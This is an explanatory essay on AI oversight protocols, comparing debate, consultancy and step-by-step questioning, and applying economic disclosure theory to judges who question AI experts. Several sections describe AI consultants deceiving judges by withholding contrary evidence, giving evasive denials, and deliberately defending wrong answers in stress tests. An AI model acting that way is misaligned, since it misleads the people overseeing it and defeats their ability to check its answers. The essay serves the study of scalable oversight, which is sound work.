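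The experiment tested largely unguided questioning. After each of the consultant's turns except the last, the judge received the transcript and a standard instruction to "choose an impactful question", with "Why do you claim that..." as a sample opening. The instruction did not mention contrary evidence or the case for the other answer. On the closed tasks, it included a warning about unverified quotes, although there were no quotes to verify.

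Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. Part of the advantage may come from length, because each speaker had 150 words per turn, so two debaters could write twice as much as one consultant. On the closed tasks, the strongest judge was most accurate when it answered alone, less accurate after a debate, and least accurate after questioning a consultant.

Kenton and colleagues also cut both protocols from three turns to one. In a one-turn consultancy, the judge gives its verdict right after the opening argument, without asking any questions. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring U, the accuracy without questioning. The cut did not significantly change accuracy, so Q − U in the recovery formula would be about zero, and questioning would have recovered almost none of the gap.

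That estimate applies to a model following a vague instruction and asking at most two questions. The questions and the consultant's extra text were also added or removed together, so a benefit from one could have hidden harm from the other. Kenton and colleagues call their result consistent with Khan and colleagues' earlier study on stories. That is true for debate, but in consultancy the earlier study found that more rounds helped.

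### Does the even split make consultancy look worse?

Critics of the even split object that nobody would choose an adviser who defends the wrong answer half the time, so a win for debate over such an adviser proves little. Kenton and colleagues, like Michael and colleagues, meant the split to simulate a worst case of training on human feedback.

In *Open consultancy*, Roger proposes rewarding the consultant for being convincing. He defends this scheme with an example in which the true answer is slightly easier to defend on average, but the success of any single argument depends heavily on luck. A debate in this example picks the true answer only about half the time, because it compares just one argument for each side. A consultant that must choose which answer to defend before knowing its luck does best by always choosing the true one. Roger calls some of the example's assumptions unrealistic.

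Roger also points out that a consultant free to choose its answer can reason before committing to one. If a question requires a long calculation, a consultant with an assigned answer has little reason to do the calculation openly, because half the time the result would refute the answer it has to defend. He gave a 70% chance that a trained open consultant would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on the reading task.

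In the comments, Julian Michael replied that debaters could choose their answers too, so the fair comparison is with an open form of debate. Another commenter disputed the assumption that true answers are more convincing. An expert could give a non-expert plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and the non-expert might accept either argument until they saw both. When the false answer is more convincing, an assigned consultant at least has to defend the truth in half the sessions.

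Kenton and colleagues tested a version of open consultancy without running new sessions. They kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the consultant model gave when asked directly. The consultant's choice was correct on 88% of the extractive questions, 84% of the closed ones and 71% of the multimodal ones.

The judge was about equally convinced by the consultant's correct and incorrect choices. Such a judge cannot do better than accepting every answer. On the extractive tasks, accepting every answer would score 88%, while believing 90% of them regardless of their truth would score about 80%. In open debate, where an opponent attacked the chosen answer, the judge rejected somewhat more correct choices but far more wrong ones.

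The ranking was different for overall accuracy. Open consultancy beat open debate on the extractive tasks, and the strongest judge did about equally well with both on the other tasks. Open consultancy therefore looks good for someone who only wants answers from a model that is usually right, but it did little for someone who needs to find out when the model is wrong. A high average can hide that failure, which is the best reason for testing the worst case.

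The same data weaken the objection that forced lying handicaps consultancy. Consultants fooled judges more often when they had chosen the wrong answer than when they had been assigned it. Kenton and colleagues think this is because a model chooses wrong answers mainly on hard questions, while assigned wrong answers are spread across easy and hard ones. But they did not train their consultant to be convincing, so Roger's proposal remains untested.

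Reporting results for honest and dishonest consultants separately would settle much of the dispute. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose scoring any protocol by how much better an expert does by telling the truth than by deceiving. The gap between h and d in consultancy is a measure of this kind. If the consultant is right with probability r, then

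judge accuracy = r·h + (1 − r)(1 − d)

With the rates estimated earlier for Khan and colleagues' human judges (h = 0.92, d = 0.36), consultancy would match debate's 88% accuracy if the consultant were right about 86% of the time. But a judge who accepted every answer without asking anything would then be right 86% of the time. Judges who knew that the consultant was usually right would probably trust it more, which would change both rates.

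### A consultant that argues only for its own answer

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) removes forced lying. A model called the proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argues for it. The judge, a weaker model, sees the problem and the solution and decides whether the solution is correct. In the debate version, a critic that hasn't been assigned a side also says whether it agrees.

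The researchers first tried letting the judge ask questions, using Qwen3.5-122B. They found no significant effect on accuracy and left questions out of the main experiments. They give no figures for these preliminary tests, so the result is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the one-turn comparison of 2024.

Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The score rose mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. An opponent can therefore be useful even when the consultant never has to defend an answer it believes is wrong.

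Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three pairs that benefited, verdicts with and without the later rebuttals agreed 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not close the gap. In Arnesen and colleagues' study, a second consultant closed most of the gap, but the two consultants in that study argued for opposite answers. The judge seems to need an independent case against the answer, which a second advocate supplies only if it disagrees.

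In the two pairs where the critic made no difference, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judges also checked less for themselves. In a sample of correct verdicts from one of these pairs, the judge checked the solution in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

### Checking reasoning and searching for a missing passage

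A judge who doubts a claim about a hidden story has to ask the consultant for the passage that would refute it, whereas a judge can check a computer program directly by trying an input and seeing what the program does. The consultant can mislead the judge about where to look, but it cannot withhold the program. The judge then uses questions mainly to find a step worth checking, and is limited by its own skill and effort.

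Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong on closed tasks. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge had made a mistake in logic, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. In the other 12, which concerned common misconceptions, half the errors came from an ambiguous question, and only one debate could not be settled without outside information. By contrast, missing evidence was the most common cause of error when people judged consultancies about stories.

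Results from the two settings should therefore not be pooled. Questions may help a judge who cannot see the whole problem even if they add nothing for an AI judge that can. And a judge that catches bad reasoning by asking about it might still be unable to get a dishonest consultant to reveal a hidden passage.

### Challenging an answer step by step

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes the most structured questioning by current models. One model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and breaks its case into three to five claims that can be checked separately. A second model, the verifier, accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. The prover may change its answer under questioning, so the researchers treat an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

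Zhang and colleagues used two sets of hard questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and Humanity's Last Exam covers expert knowledge in many fields. The researchers later divided the results by whether the prover's first answer was right.

| Questions | Prover / verifier | Wrong first answers accepted unchanged | Right first answers accepted unchanged |
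|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

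On GPQA Diamond, the first two verifiers separated right answers from wrong ones well, though they rejected at least a third of the right ones. On the harder exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess at all. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious because this difference could be due to chance.

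Sedoc and colleagues distinguish faulty inferences from false premises. Questions about how one step follows from another can expose a faulty inference even when the verifier lacks the answer. Catching a false premise that the prover states with confidence requires some knowledge of the subject. Their main evidence is that GPT-5.4-mini accepted only about 15 of 93 chemistry answers, though every answer it accepted was correct.

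One comparison bears directly on the value of asking. When Haiku was free to accept at once, it accepted 77% of Sonnet's GPQA answers, and 84% of those were right. When it had to make at least one challenge first, it accepted 65%, and 90% of those were right. The required challenge kept out roughly 11 wrong answers and 12 right ones. Since the prover had far more right answers than wrong ones, that is a real improvement in selection, though these were separate runs and chance may account for some of it. (The table's figures for this pair show fewer acceptances than either.)

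In these runs the prover defended its own best answer. Zhang and colleagues added two stress tests in which Sonnet had the correct answer but had to choose a plausible wrong one and defend it. In the second test, it was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep its defence convincing. Haiku, the verifier, was told none of this and accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers (6%) in the first test and 18 of 198 (9%) in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

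Haiku accepted deliberate falsehoods less often than Sonnet's honest mistakes on the same set of questions, although it accepted only seven honest mistakes. A likely reason is that honest mistakes cluster on questions that are hard for both models, while the stress tests put a wrong answer on every question, including easy ones. The verifier could also reject an answer on first reading, so the low acceptance rates do not show that its challenges exposed the deception. The prover lacked the main advantage a dishonest consultant had in the reading task, which was a private source it could hide.

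### How far AI judges can stand in for people

In the reading task, both AI and human judges did worse with a single consultant than with two debaters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, GPT-4o and the small model Qwen-2.5-7B, like people, became more accurate when a consultant argued for the truth and much less accurate when the consultant was wrong.

The effects differ in size between AI and human judges. Debate's lead over consultancy was 22 points with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and 10 with people. Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges were overconfident, especially in consultancy, favoured longer arguments and sometimes believed unverified quotes after being told not to. AI judges rated one version of Claude 2.1 far more persuasive than one version of GPT-3.5, but human judges got very similar results with both. Arguments selected to persuade a model may therefore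 be a poor guide to what persuades a person.

The difference persists in newer models. Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on their technology statements from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both models started far above the human judges, who began at 41%, so a debate had less room to improve their accuracy and more room to lower it. Zhang and colleagues note that simulations between models leave out human attention, responsibility and fatigue, which affect how many checks a person can do properly.

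AI judges are more useful for deciding which experiments to repeat with people. With a model as judge, researchers could easily keep the consultant's text the same and remove only the questions. They could just as easily replace a general request for "an impactful question" with the tactics that the New York participants worked out, such as asking for the words between two quotes. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues ran those comparisons.

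## Why a consultant's silence tells the judge little

Judges in the reading experiments often asked directly whether anything in the story counted against the consultant's answer, and got no useful reply. Economists have studied a version of this problem since around 1980, usually with a seller who knows the product and a buyer who does not. Their models show when a listener should treat a speaker's silence as evidence against the speaker's claim, and why a judge who has not read the story can rarely do so.

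### What a denial is worth

Suppose a judge thinks the consultant is equally likely to be honest or dishonest and asks for contrary evidence. The consultant replies that there is none. Let a be the share of honest consultants who would give this reply, and b the share of dishonest ones who would. By Bayes' rule, the judge's belief that the consultant is honest should become

P(honest | denial) = a / (a + b)

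Honest consultants will usually deny having contrary evidence because a story offers little support for a wrong answer, and dishonest ones will usually deny it because they are hiding it. If, for illustration, 80% of honest consultants and 70% of dishonest ones deny having any, a denial raises the judge's belief that the consultant is honest from 50% to 0.80/1.50, or 53%. None of the experiments measured these rates.

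A judge can learn much more from an opponent's silence. Suppose an opponent who has read the story finds no refutation for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The judge's belief in an unrefuted claim should then rise from 50% to 0.90/1.20, or 75%.

| What the judge observes | How often, if the claim is true | How often, if it is false | Belief in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant denies contrary evidence | 80% | 70% | 53% |
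| Consultant mentions some | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Opponent offers no refutation | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Opponent offers an apparent refutation | 10% | 70% | 13% |

A judge who relied only on the consultant's reply would be right 55% of the time, compared with 80% for a judge who relied only on whether the opponent had a refutation. The 80% figure depends on the opponent's skill. If the opponent refuted only 30% of false claims, the judge's belief in an unrefuted claim would move to just 56%. That fits the New York sessions in which GPT-4 barely engaged with the other side and debate did no better than consultancy.

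A consultant who has denied something once will normally deny it again, so asking a second time adds almost no evidence. If the denials were independent, nine of them would bring the judge's confidence to about 75%.

The dishonest consultant also chooses how often to deny. If judges treated an admission as a bad sign, dishonest consultants could deny contrary evidence every time, and a denial would then lower the judge's belief to 44%. If judges preferred a frank admission, dishonest consultants could offer a harmless one. A dishonest consultant can give whichever reply earns trust, because neither reply carries a penalty and the consultant benefits from the same verdict whatever the truth is. An opponent can't use silence in the same way, since it loses by withholding a good refutation.

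Dishonest consultants find it harder to fake a response when the judge asks for a particular kind of passage. Suppose half of honest consultants can quote something that rules out the other answer, and only 5% of dishonest ones can find a quote that appears to do so. Such a quote raises the judge's belief that the consultant is honest from 50% to 91%. Dishonest consultants can't raise the 5% by trying harder to please the judge, because they can't change the words of the story. But half of honest consultants would also fail to produce a quote, and a failure lowers the judge's belief to 34%.

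### How scepticism can force disclosure

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how a listener can sometimes prevent a speaker from gaining by staying silent. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns a larger commission the more he sells. He can withhold any of the data but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising.

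For example, suppose a product has a quality of 1, 2, 3 or 4, with equal odds. The seller has a certificate of its quality that nobody can forge, and may show it or say nothing. Buyers pay what they think the product is worth on average.

Suppose buyers read nothing into silence at first and pay 2.5, the average of all four qualities, for a product without a certificate. Sellers of 3s and 4s will show their certificates to get more. Buyers then realise that a silent seller must have a 1 or a 2, and they cut the price to 1.5. The seller of a 2 now does better by showing the certificate. Only the seller of a 1 stays silent, so buyers pay 1 for anything without a certificate, and that seller gains nothing by hiding the product's quality.

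Milgrom proved the general result that the buyer assumes anything the salesman withholds is as unfavourable as it could be, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything that matters to the purchase. Nobody has to catch the salesman in a lie or find the hidden data. If the same logic held in consultancy, a judge could get full disclosure by announcing that any omission would count against the consultant.

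### When there may be nothing to show

The argument requires not only honest certificates but also a buyer who can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom points out that his buyer can do this because he can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggested relaxing this assumption by making the amount of data random and unverifiable, but did not pursue it. Ronald Dye took up the problem in 1985, for a speaker who might really have no information to disclose.

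In the certificate example, low certificates can stay hidden if half the sellers never received one. Among eight typical sellers, four have no certificate, and their products are worth 2.5 on average, or 10 in total. The other four have certificates showing values of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the sellers with the 1 and the 2 stay silent, the six silent sellers' products are worth 13 in total, so buyers pay 13/6, or about 2.17, for each. The seller with the 2 gets more by hiding the certificate than by showing it, while the seller with the 3 still gains by showing it, so nobody has a reason to change.

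Buyers in this example are as sceptical as they should be. They know that some silent sellers are hiding bad news but can't tell which ones, so they pay all of them less. Sellers who really have no certificate lose by this, since they get 2.17 for products worth 2.5 on average.

How much stays hidden depends on how believable the excuse is. If only a tenth of sellers lacked a certificate, buyers would pay about 1.46 for silent sellers' products, and only the sellers of 1s would hide anything.

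In the reading task, the excuse is very believable. The judge knows the consultant has read the story, but not whether the story contains contrary evidence. An honest consultant often has none to show, and can prove this only by showing the whole text, which would take about 55 rounds. A judge who assumed the worst about everything left unproved would reject honest and dishonest consultants alike and score 50%. Something similar happened in the consultancy on "Out of the Iron Womb!", where the judge turned against the correct answer partly because GPT-4 could not disprove a rivalry that the story never mentioned.

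The position numbers on quotes partly restore the original argument. When a judge can see that seven words are missing between two quotes, both sides know those words exist. An honest consultant can easily supply them, so avoiding them is suspicious, as in the "Muck Man" consultancy. But this works only near passages the consultant has already quoted.

Limited space weakens the argument in another way. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k pieces of data, fewer than the salesman has. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman reports the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest piece reported. Every salesman, even one with an excellent product, leaves things out, so an omission no longer suggests that the product is bad.

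The evidence a consultant chooses can still be informative, because the best evidence for a true answer tends to be better than the best evidence for a false one. Suppose a story has twelve lines that seem to support the true answer and six that seem to support the false one. If an honest consultant argues for the true answer and a dishonest one for the false answer, and each can give five quotes, their cases will look equally well supported. If each must give eight, the dishonest consultant has to repeat a quote or use a poor one. Asking for more evidence therefore has some value, but the judge has to keep asking until the dishonest consultant runs short, and cannot know in advance how long that will take.

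### Listeners who trust silence too much

People are also less sceptical than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested disclosure in a simple laboratory game between a sender with private information and a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

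In the certificate example where every seller has a certificate, a buyer who infers nothing from silence keeps paying silent sellers 2.5. Sellers of 1s and 2s therefore stay silent, and the buyer pays 2.5 for products worth 1.5 on average. Disclosure stops after the first step, because each further step depends on the buyer noticing who has stayed silent.

In the reading experiments, the New York judges saw the correct answer after every session, which gave them a chance to learn what a consultant's silence usually meant. The judges in Khan and colleagues' main test were not shown the answers. Someone overseeing an AI system on hard questions will often lack this feedback too, since a person who could look up the right answer would have less need of the system.

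In both experiments, the wrong verdicts came mostly from judges believing dishonest consultants. This is what we would expect if judges were too trusting, but it doesn't prove that they were, because a judge who drew every inference correctly would still sometimes believe a good liar. A general warning to be suspicious wouldn't help if it lowered trust in honest and dishonest consultants equally.

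### How an opponent relieves the listener

A listener who relies on scepticism has to know what the speaker wants, work out what evidence the speaker might have, and draw the right conclusion from what is missing. In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition between interested parties can make much of this unnecessary. If the parties have the relevant evidence and opposed interests, one of them gains by producing evidence to correct any wrong decision the listener is about to make, so the listener only has to respond to what they show.

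The certificate example shows this if we add a rival firm that has a copy of every certificate and gains when the buyer pays less. The buyer is now naive and pays 2.5 unless someone shows a certificate. The seller shows the 3s and 4s, as before, and the rival shows the 1s and 2s. If neither shows anything, there is no certificate, and 2.5 is the right price on average.

| Product | Price with a sceptical buyer and no rival | Price with a naive buyer and a rival |
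|---|---|---|
| Certified 1 | 2.17 | 1 |
| Certified 2 | 2.17 | 2 |
| Certified 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Certified 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No certificate (worth 2.5 on average) | 2.17 | 2.5 |

The naive buyer does better with a rival's help than the sceptical buyer does without it. Sellers without a certificate benefit too, because the rival's silence supports their claim that they have nothing to show. Similarly, an opponent in a debate can help an honest expert whose answer is correct but hard to prove. The judge has less reason to worry about hidden evidence when someone who would gain from revealing it has looked and found none.

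The example works neatly because the rival has every certificate, wants to use them and can prove its claims. Debates about QuALITY stories come fairly close to this, since both debaters have the text, they want opposite verdicts and the system verifies their quotes. They still have to notice the right passage and fit it into their arguments, which honest debaters in New York sometimes failed to do.

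Competition does less to keep speakers honest when they can lie freely. *Trust me* (2022) describes an experiment in which sellers with low-quality products lied more when they competed with each other, including those who most disliked lying. Buyers did not allow for this and held much the same beliefs with or without competition. The sellers were competing for customers, which is different from disputing a single fact and quoting proof. So having two advocates does not guarantee honesty if neither can expose the other's lies.

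*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) extended the theory to senders who start with no private information and choose what to find out and pass on. Two senders with completely opposed interests reveal everything in equilibrium, given a technical condition on their payoffs. But Gentzkow and Kamenica warn that competition can leave the listener worse off when adding a sender means the listener learns something new but no longer learns something else.

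### Searching for the passage at random

A judge without an opponent can try to find the contrary evidence by requesting passages from parts of the story that the consultant has not mentioned. Under the quotation limit that Michael and colleagues set, each request can cover about 1.8% of an average story. If one short passage would settle the question and the judge picks places at random, that is also the chance of finding it. Over the four rounds of an average human consultancy, the judge finds it with probability

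1 − (1 − 500/27,700)⁴ ≈ 7%

This assumes the consultant supplies everything the judge asks for. It also treats the decisive passage as a single point. If the passage is 100 characters long and makes sense only when complete, the chance is closer to 6%. If the story contains three separate passages that would each settle the matter, the chance rises to about 20%.

Even if no two requests overlap, the judge needs about 28 of them for an even chance of finding a single decisive passage. In the New York scoring system, 28 extra rounds would lower the judge's score by 1.4 points, more than the judge would lose by stopping immediately at 50%.

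Finding nothing is also weak evidence. Suppose every story contains one decisive passage when the consultant's answer is wrong and none when it is right. If four random requests turn up nothing, the judge's belief in the consultant should rise only from 50% to 52%, slightly less than it did after a simple denial in the earlier illustration.

Judges are much more likely to find the passage if they have a clue about where to look. If a judge could narrow the search to the right tenth of the story, four requests would cover 2,000 of that section's 2,770 characters and find the passage about 72% of the time. But the clue usually has to come from something the consultant has already said, and a careful consultant will reveal as little as possible. In a debate, an opponent that has noticed the passage can quote it in its first speech.

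### Questions that count as evidence

Random requests have an advantage over asking for contrary evidence because the judge chooses them and the consultant cannot predict them. Zhang and colleagues build their conditions for reliable questioning on this idea. They count a question as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model answers. They also work out how many such questions a person needs to ask before accepting the claim.

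The reviewer starts with an evidence value of 1. A failed check ends the review and the reviewer rejects the claim. Each passed check divides the value by

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

Here q is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c is a lower limit on the chance that the reviewer performs the check correctly. The reviewer accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of accepting a false claim that the reviewer will tolerate. For a 5% risk, the value must reach 20. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the limits hold, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to everything the reviewer has asked.

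If a liar can always answer a question satisfactorily, then q = 1 and a satisfactory answer does not change the evidence value. "Is there contrary evidence?" is such a question. Honest and dishonest consultants might answer it satisfactorily at different rates, as in the 80% and 70% illustration, but a dishonest consultant can always match the honest rate.

In the conference example, the model's timetable has ten sessions. Before the conversation starts, the organiser writes down everything that must be true for the timetable to have no conflicts. Each session needs its speakers and room to be available, which gives ten requirements. None of the 45 pairs of sessions can clash over a room or over a speaker, which adds another 90. The organiser then draws requirements at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

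Suppose a speaker, Lee, has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organiser draws the requirement that these two sessions don't clash, the claim fails whatever explanation the model gives, because the recorded times overlap. The model also can't steer the organiser away from that requirement, because the list was complete before the model produced any output.

Even this well-designed check is weak when the list is long. A timetable with one conflict passes a random check 99% of the time. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, q̄ is 0.991 and the organiser needs 332 passed checks to reach the threshold of 20. After 20 checks, the value would be only about 1.2. Going through all 100 requirements once would be quicker and, if the organiser made no mistakes, would show whether the timetable meets them all.

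The organiser may also want to follow up on suspicious answers. Zhang and colleagues allow this as long as each round has a fixed chance of being a random check and the model cannot distinguish the random questions from the others. Only the random checks provide guaranteed evidence. If a fifth of the rounds are random on average, the organiser needs 1,663 passed checks. The follow-up questions might well find a conflict sooner, but nobody can say in advance how likely that is.

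Questioning becomes practical when each check is strong. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers). A reviewer can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones, which takes much less work than redoing the whole multiplication. If the claimed product is wrong, the two sides will differ at least half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, with five such checks, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most about 3%, and the chance of accepting a correct one is at least 91%. These figures rest on untested assumptions about how reliably people carry out each check.

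The reading task does not meet the condition that a false claim must have a known chance of failing. A conflict in the timetable violates at least one item on the organiser's list, but a judge cannot write such a list for a story. A wrong answer about a character's motive may conflict only with two or three passages taken together. In "The Cool War", for example, Pashkov pocketing an invoice means little until the reader learns where he leaves it. So the judge cannot justify any value of q below 1.

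Another problem is that the judge sees only the passages the consultant supplies. The judge could treat any refusal to supply one as a failed check, but Zhang and colleagues' guarantees don't cover tasks whose evidence is unavailable. They do accept that dialogue may still be useful for those tasks.

Even on the generous assumption that each wrong answer is contradicted by one short passage the judge is sure to recognise, random requests would be valid checks but each would have only a 1.8% chance of exposing a wrong answer. To reduce the risk of accepting a wrong answer to 5%, the judge would need about 165 requests that turned up no contradiction, three times as many as it would take to see the whole story.

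Letting the judge search the text for specific words could make some questions much stronger. In the consultancy on "The Desert and the Stars", a search for "farmer" would have exposed a false denial at once. Word searches can test only some claims, but they don't depend on the consultant's cooperation.

### Choosing what to check

Sometimes a listener has time to check only part of the evidence. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) asked how the listener should use a single check. In one of their examples, a worker describes his performance in two previous jobs, and the employer has time to interview only one of those employers. In another, a decision maker hears from a consultant who wants a project to go ahead whatever the facts are.

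Suppose the worker's score in each job is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the employer wants to hire the worker if the two scores add up to at least 1. An employer who ignores what the worker says can call the worker's first employer and hire if that score is at least ½. This gives the wrong decision a quarter of the time. A better rule is to let the worker choose which reference to offer, and hire if that score is at least ⅔. The decision is then wrong one time in six, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better.

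The worker's choice helps because the employer has set a demanding standard for it. If the standard were lower, too many weak candidates could point to one good job. New York judges did something similar when they told an expert what it would have to prove, although they could not work out the best standard.

In other cases, the listener should choose at random what to check. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a lawyer who claims that two witnesses contradict each other, when the judge has time to investigate only one of them. The judge can't tell from one witness's account alone whether the two conflict. Under the best rule, the lawyer states what each witness said, and the judge checks one of these statements at random and accepts the claim if that statement is accurate. With ten equally likely accounts for each witness, this rule gives the wrong decision 5% of the time, compared with 9% for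 the best rule without randomness.

No rule can prevent every mistake. Suppose the employer wants only workers who did well in both jobs. A worker who did well only in the first job, or only in the second, can say exactly what a worker who did well in both would say. Whichever former employer the interviewer calls, one of these two unqualified workers will pass the check. Glazer and Rubinstein show that under any rule, the chance of rejecting the qualified worker and the chances of hiring each unqualified one must add up to at least 1. If the three kinds of worker are equally common, the employer is wrong at least a third of the time. They also show that when there are two things to check, the best rule is never wrong more than a third of the time.

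A consultancy judge is in a weaker position than this employer, who knows there are exactly two jobs and can learn the truth about either one without the worker's help.

Speakers may also change what they reveal when they expect people to check. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a sender who addresses many people, each of whom can verify the message with some effort. When verification gets easier, the sender does best by revealing less, because a message that leaves the public very sure of something prompts more people to check it. The paper contrasts this with the usual result for a single listener, so the finding may not apply to a consultant facing one judge. It is more relevant to an AI model that gives the same answer to many users.

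An opponent helps the employer more than any questioning rule does. Suppose a rival applicant knows how the worker performed in both jobs and wants the employer to turn the worker down. The employer asks the rival which reference to call. If the worker did badly in either job, the rival names that one and the employer finds out. If the worker did well in both, neither reference helps the rival and the worker gets the job. The employer makes no mistakes and still needs only one call.

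## Experiments on questioning people and hearing one side

The models in the previous section describe listeners who draw the right conclusions from what they hear and from what is left out. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested how well people do this with the same two remedies, asking the speaker more questions or bringing in a second party. Most of this research is older than the AI experiments, and much of it suggests that questioning helps less than common sense would predict.

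### Questioned speakers seem more honest

Levine and McCornack (2001), in *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect*, start from earlier experiments in which listeners who asked a speaker for more information became more inclined to believe the speaker, but no better at telling lies from truths. Levine and McCornack call this the probing effect. It appeared whether or not the speaker was lying, and among people who only watched as well as those who asked the questions.

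The usual explanation was that speakers notice the listener's suspicion and adjust their behaviour to look honest. To test this, Levine and McCornack kept the speakers' behaviour constant. They filmed students defending real or false answers to a questionnaire. After each answer, an interviewer asked the student to say a little more. The researchers chose eight of these interviews, half with liars, and edited the soundtrack to make four versions. The interviewer sounded neutral in one, friendly in another and openly disbelieving in a third. In the fourth, they cut the interviewer's request so the student's two replies ran together.

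Each of 337 viewers watched one version. Those who heard an interviewer question the students rated them as more honest, although the students said and did exactly the same things in every version, so the effect must have come from the viewers. The results didn't fit the idea that questioning makes people more confident in their own judgment and so more trusting. A second experiment gave ambiguous results, and a third, with 143 people, supported a simpler explanation, that viewers apply a rule of thumb that people who have answered questions are more believable.

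In consultancy, an effect like this would leave judge accuracy unchanged. Suppose half the consultants are honest, and a judge who asks nothing believes 80% of the honest ones and 30% of the dishonest ones. If asking questions raises both figures by ten points, the judge is still right 75% of the time but accepts more wrong answers. Nobody has measured whether this happens when people question AI consultants, though Khan and colleagues' AI judge became less trusting as the rounds went on.

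The questions in the probing experiments were also very weak. "Tell me a little more" doesn't require an answer that a listener could check, and a liar can respond to it as easily as an honest person. Levine limits the effect to the simple act of hearing someone questioned on his research page, *Deception and Deception Detection*, and adds that strategic questioning can improve accuracy. In a later experiment, reported in *Deception detection and question effects* (Levine, 2023), 81 South Korean students judged interviews with Americans. Their accuracy fell to around 30% or rose as high as 65% depending on the type of question the interviewer had asked, compared with an average of about 54% across studies of lie detection.

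Levine argues that people detect lies a few points better than chance because a small number of very bad liars give themselves away to almost anyone, while most people lie fairly well. GPT-4 resembled one of these very bad liars in the New York sessions.

### Detectives who asked and detectives who watched

If listeners learn more by choosing their own questions, they should do better than people who watch someone else ask. Khan and colleagues tested this with AI consultants by comparing interactive and static consultancy, and an earlier Swedish experiment tested it with police officers. Some of the experiment's thirty students committed a mock crime involving fake drugs, and the rest did not. Thirty criminal investigators, with nearly 22 years of police experience on average, each read a case file, interrogated one student however they liked, and watched a recording of a colleague interrogating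 another student.

The officers were right 17 out of 30 times (56.7%) in both roles, which is not significantly better than guessing. With so few interrogations, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference. But it shows that long experience and complete freedom to choose the questions were not enough to make these officers good at the task.

Conversation can also help the liar. In *Does participation affect deception success?* (2001), people lied and told the truth to a friend or a stranger, in either a dialogue or a monologue. Dialogue helped the liars manage what they said and how they came across, and their partners detected deception less accurately than in monologue. A consultant who reads the judge's questions and probabilities every round gets similar feedback. In the consultancy on "The Cool War", for example, the consultant could see from the judge's questions which doubts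 remained.

### Direct questions turn some omissions into lies

A seller can hide a fault by not mentioning it, but once a buyer asks about it, the seller has to disclose it, dodge the question or lie. In *Curtailing Deception*, Schweitzer and Croson (1999) studied this choice in two negotiation experiments, one with 80 people and one with 74 pairs. Direct questions reduced deception overall in the first experiment. In the second, they were especially effective at reducing omissions but may have increased outright lies.

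Whether that is an improvement depends on what the buyer can do with a lie. The buyer can check a false statement against the facts or hold it against the seller later, but an omission leaves nothing to check. *Learn How to Detect Lies in Negotiation*, in which Harvard's Program on Negotiation summarises the research, therefore recommends that buyers prepare specific questions to guard against omissions, and rely on outside verification and written warranties to guard against lies.

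A judge in the reading task can ask the questions but has very little of the other protection.

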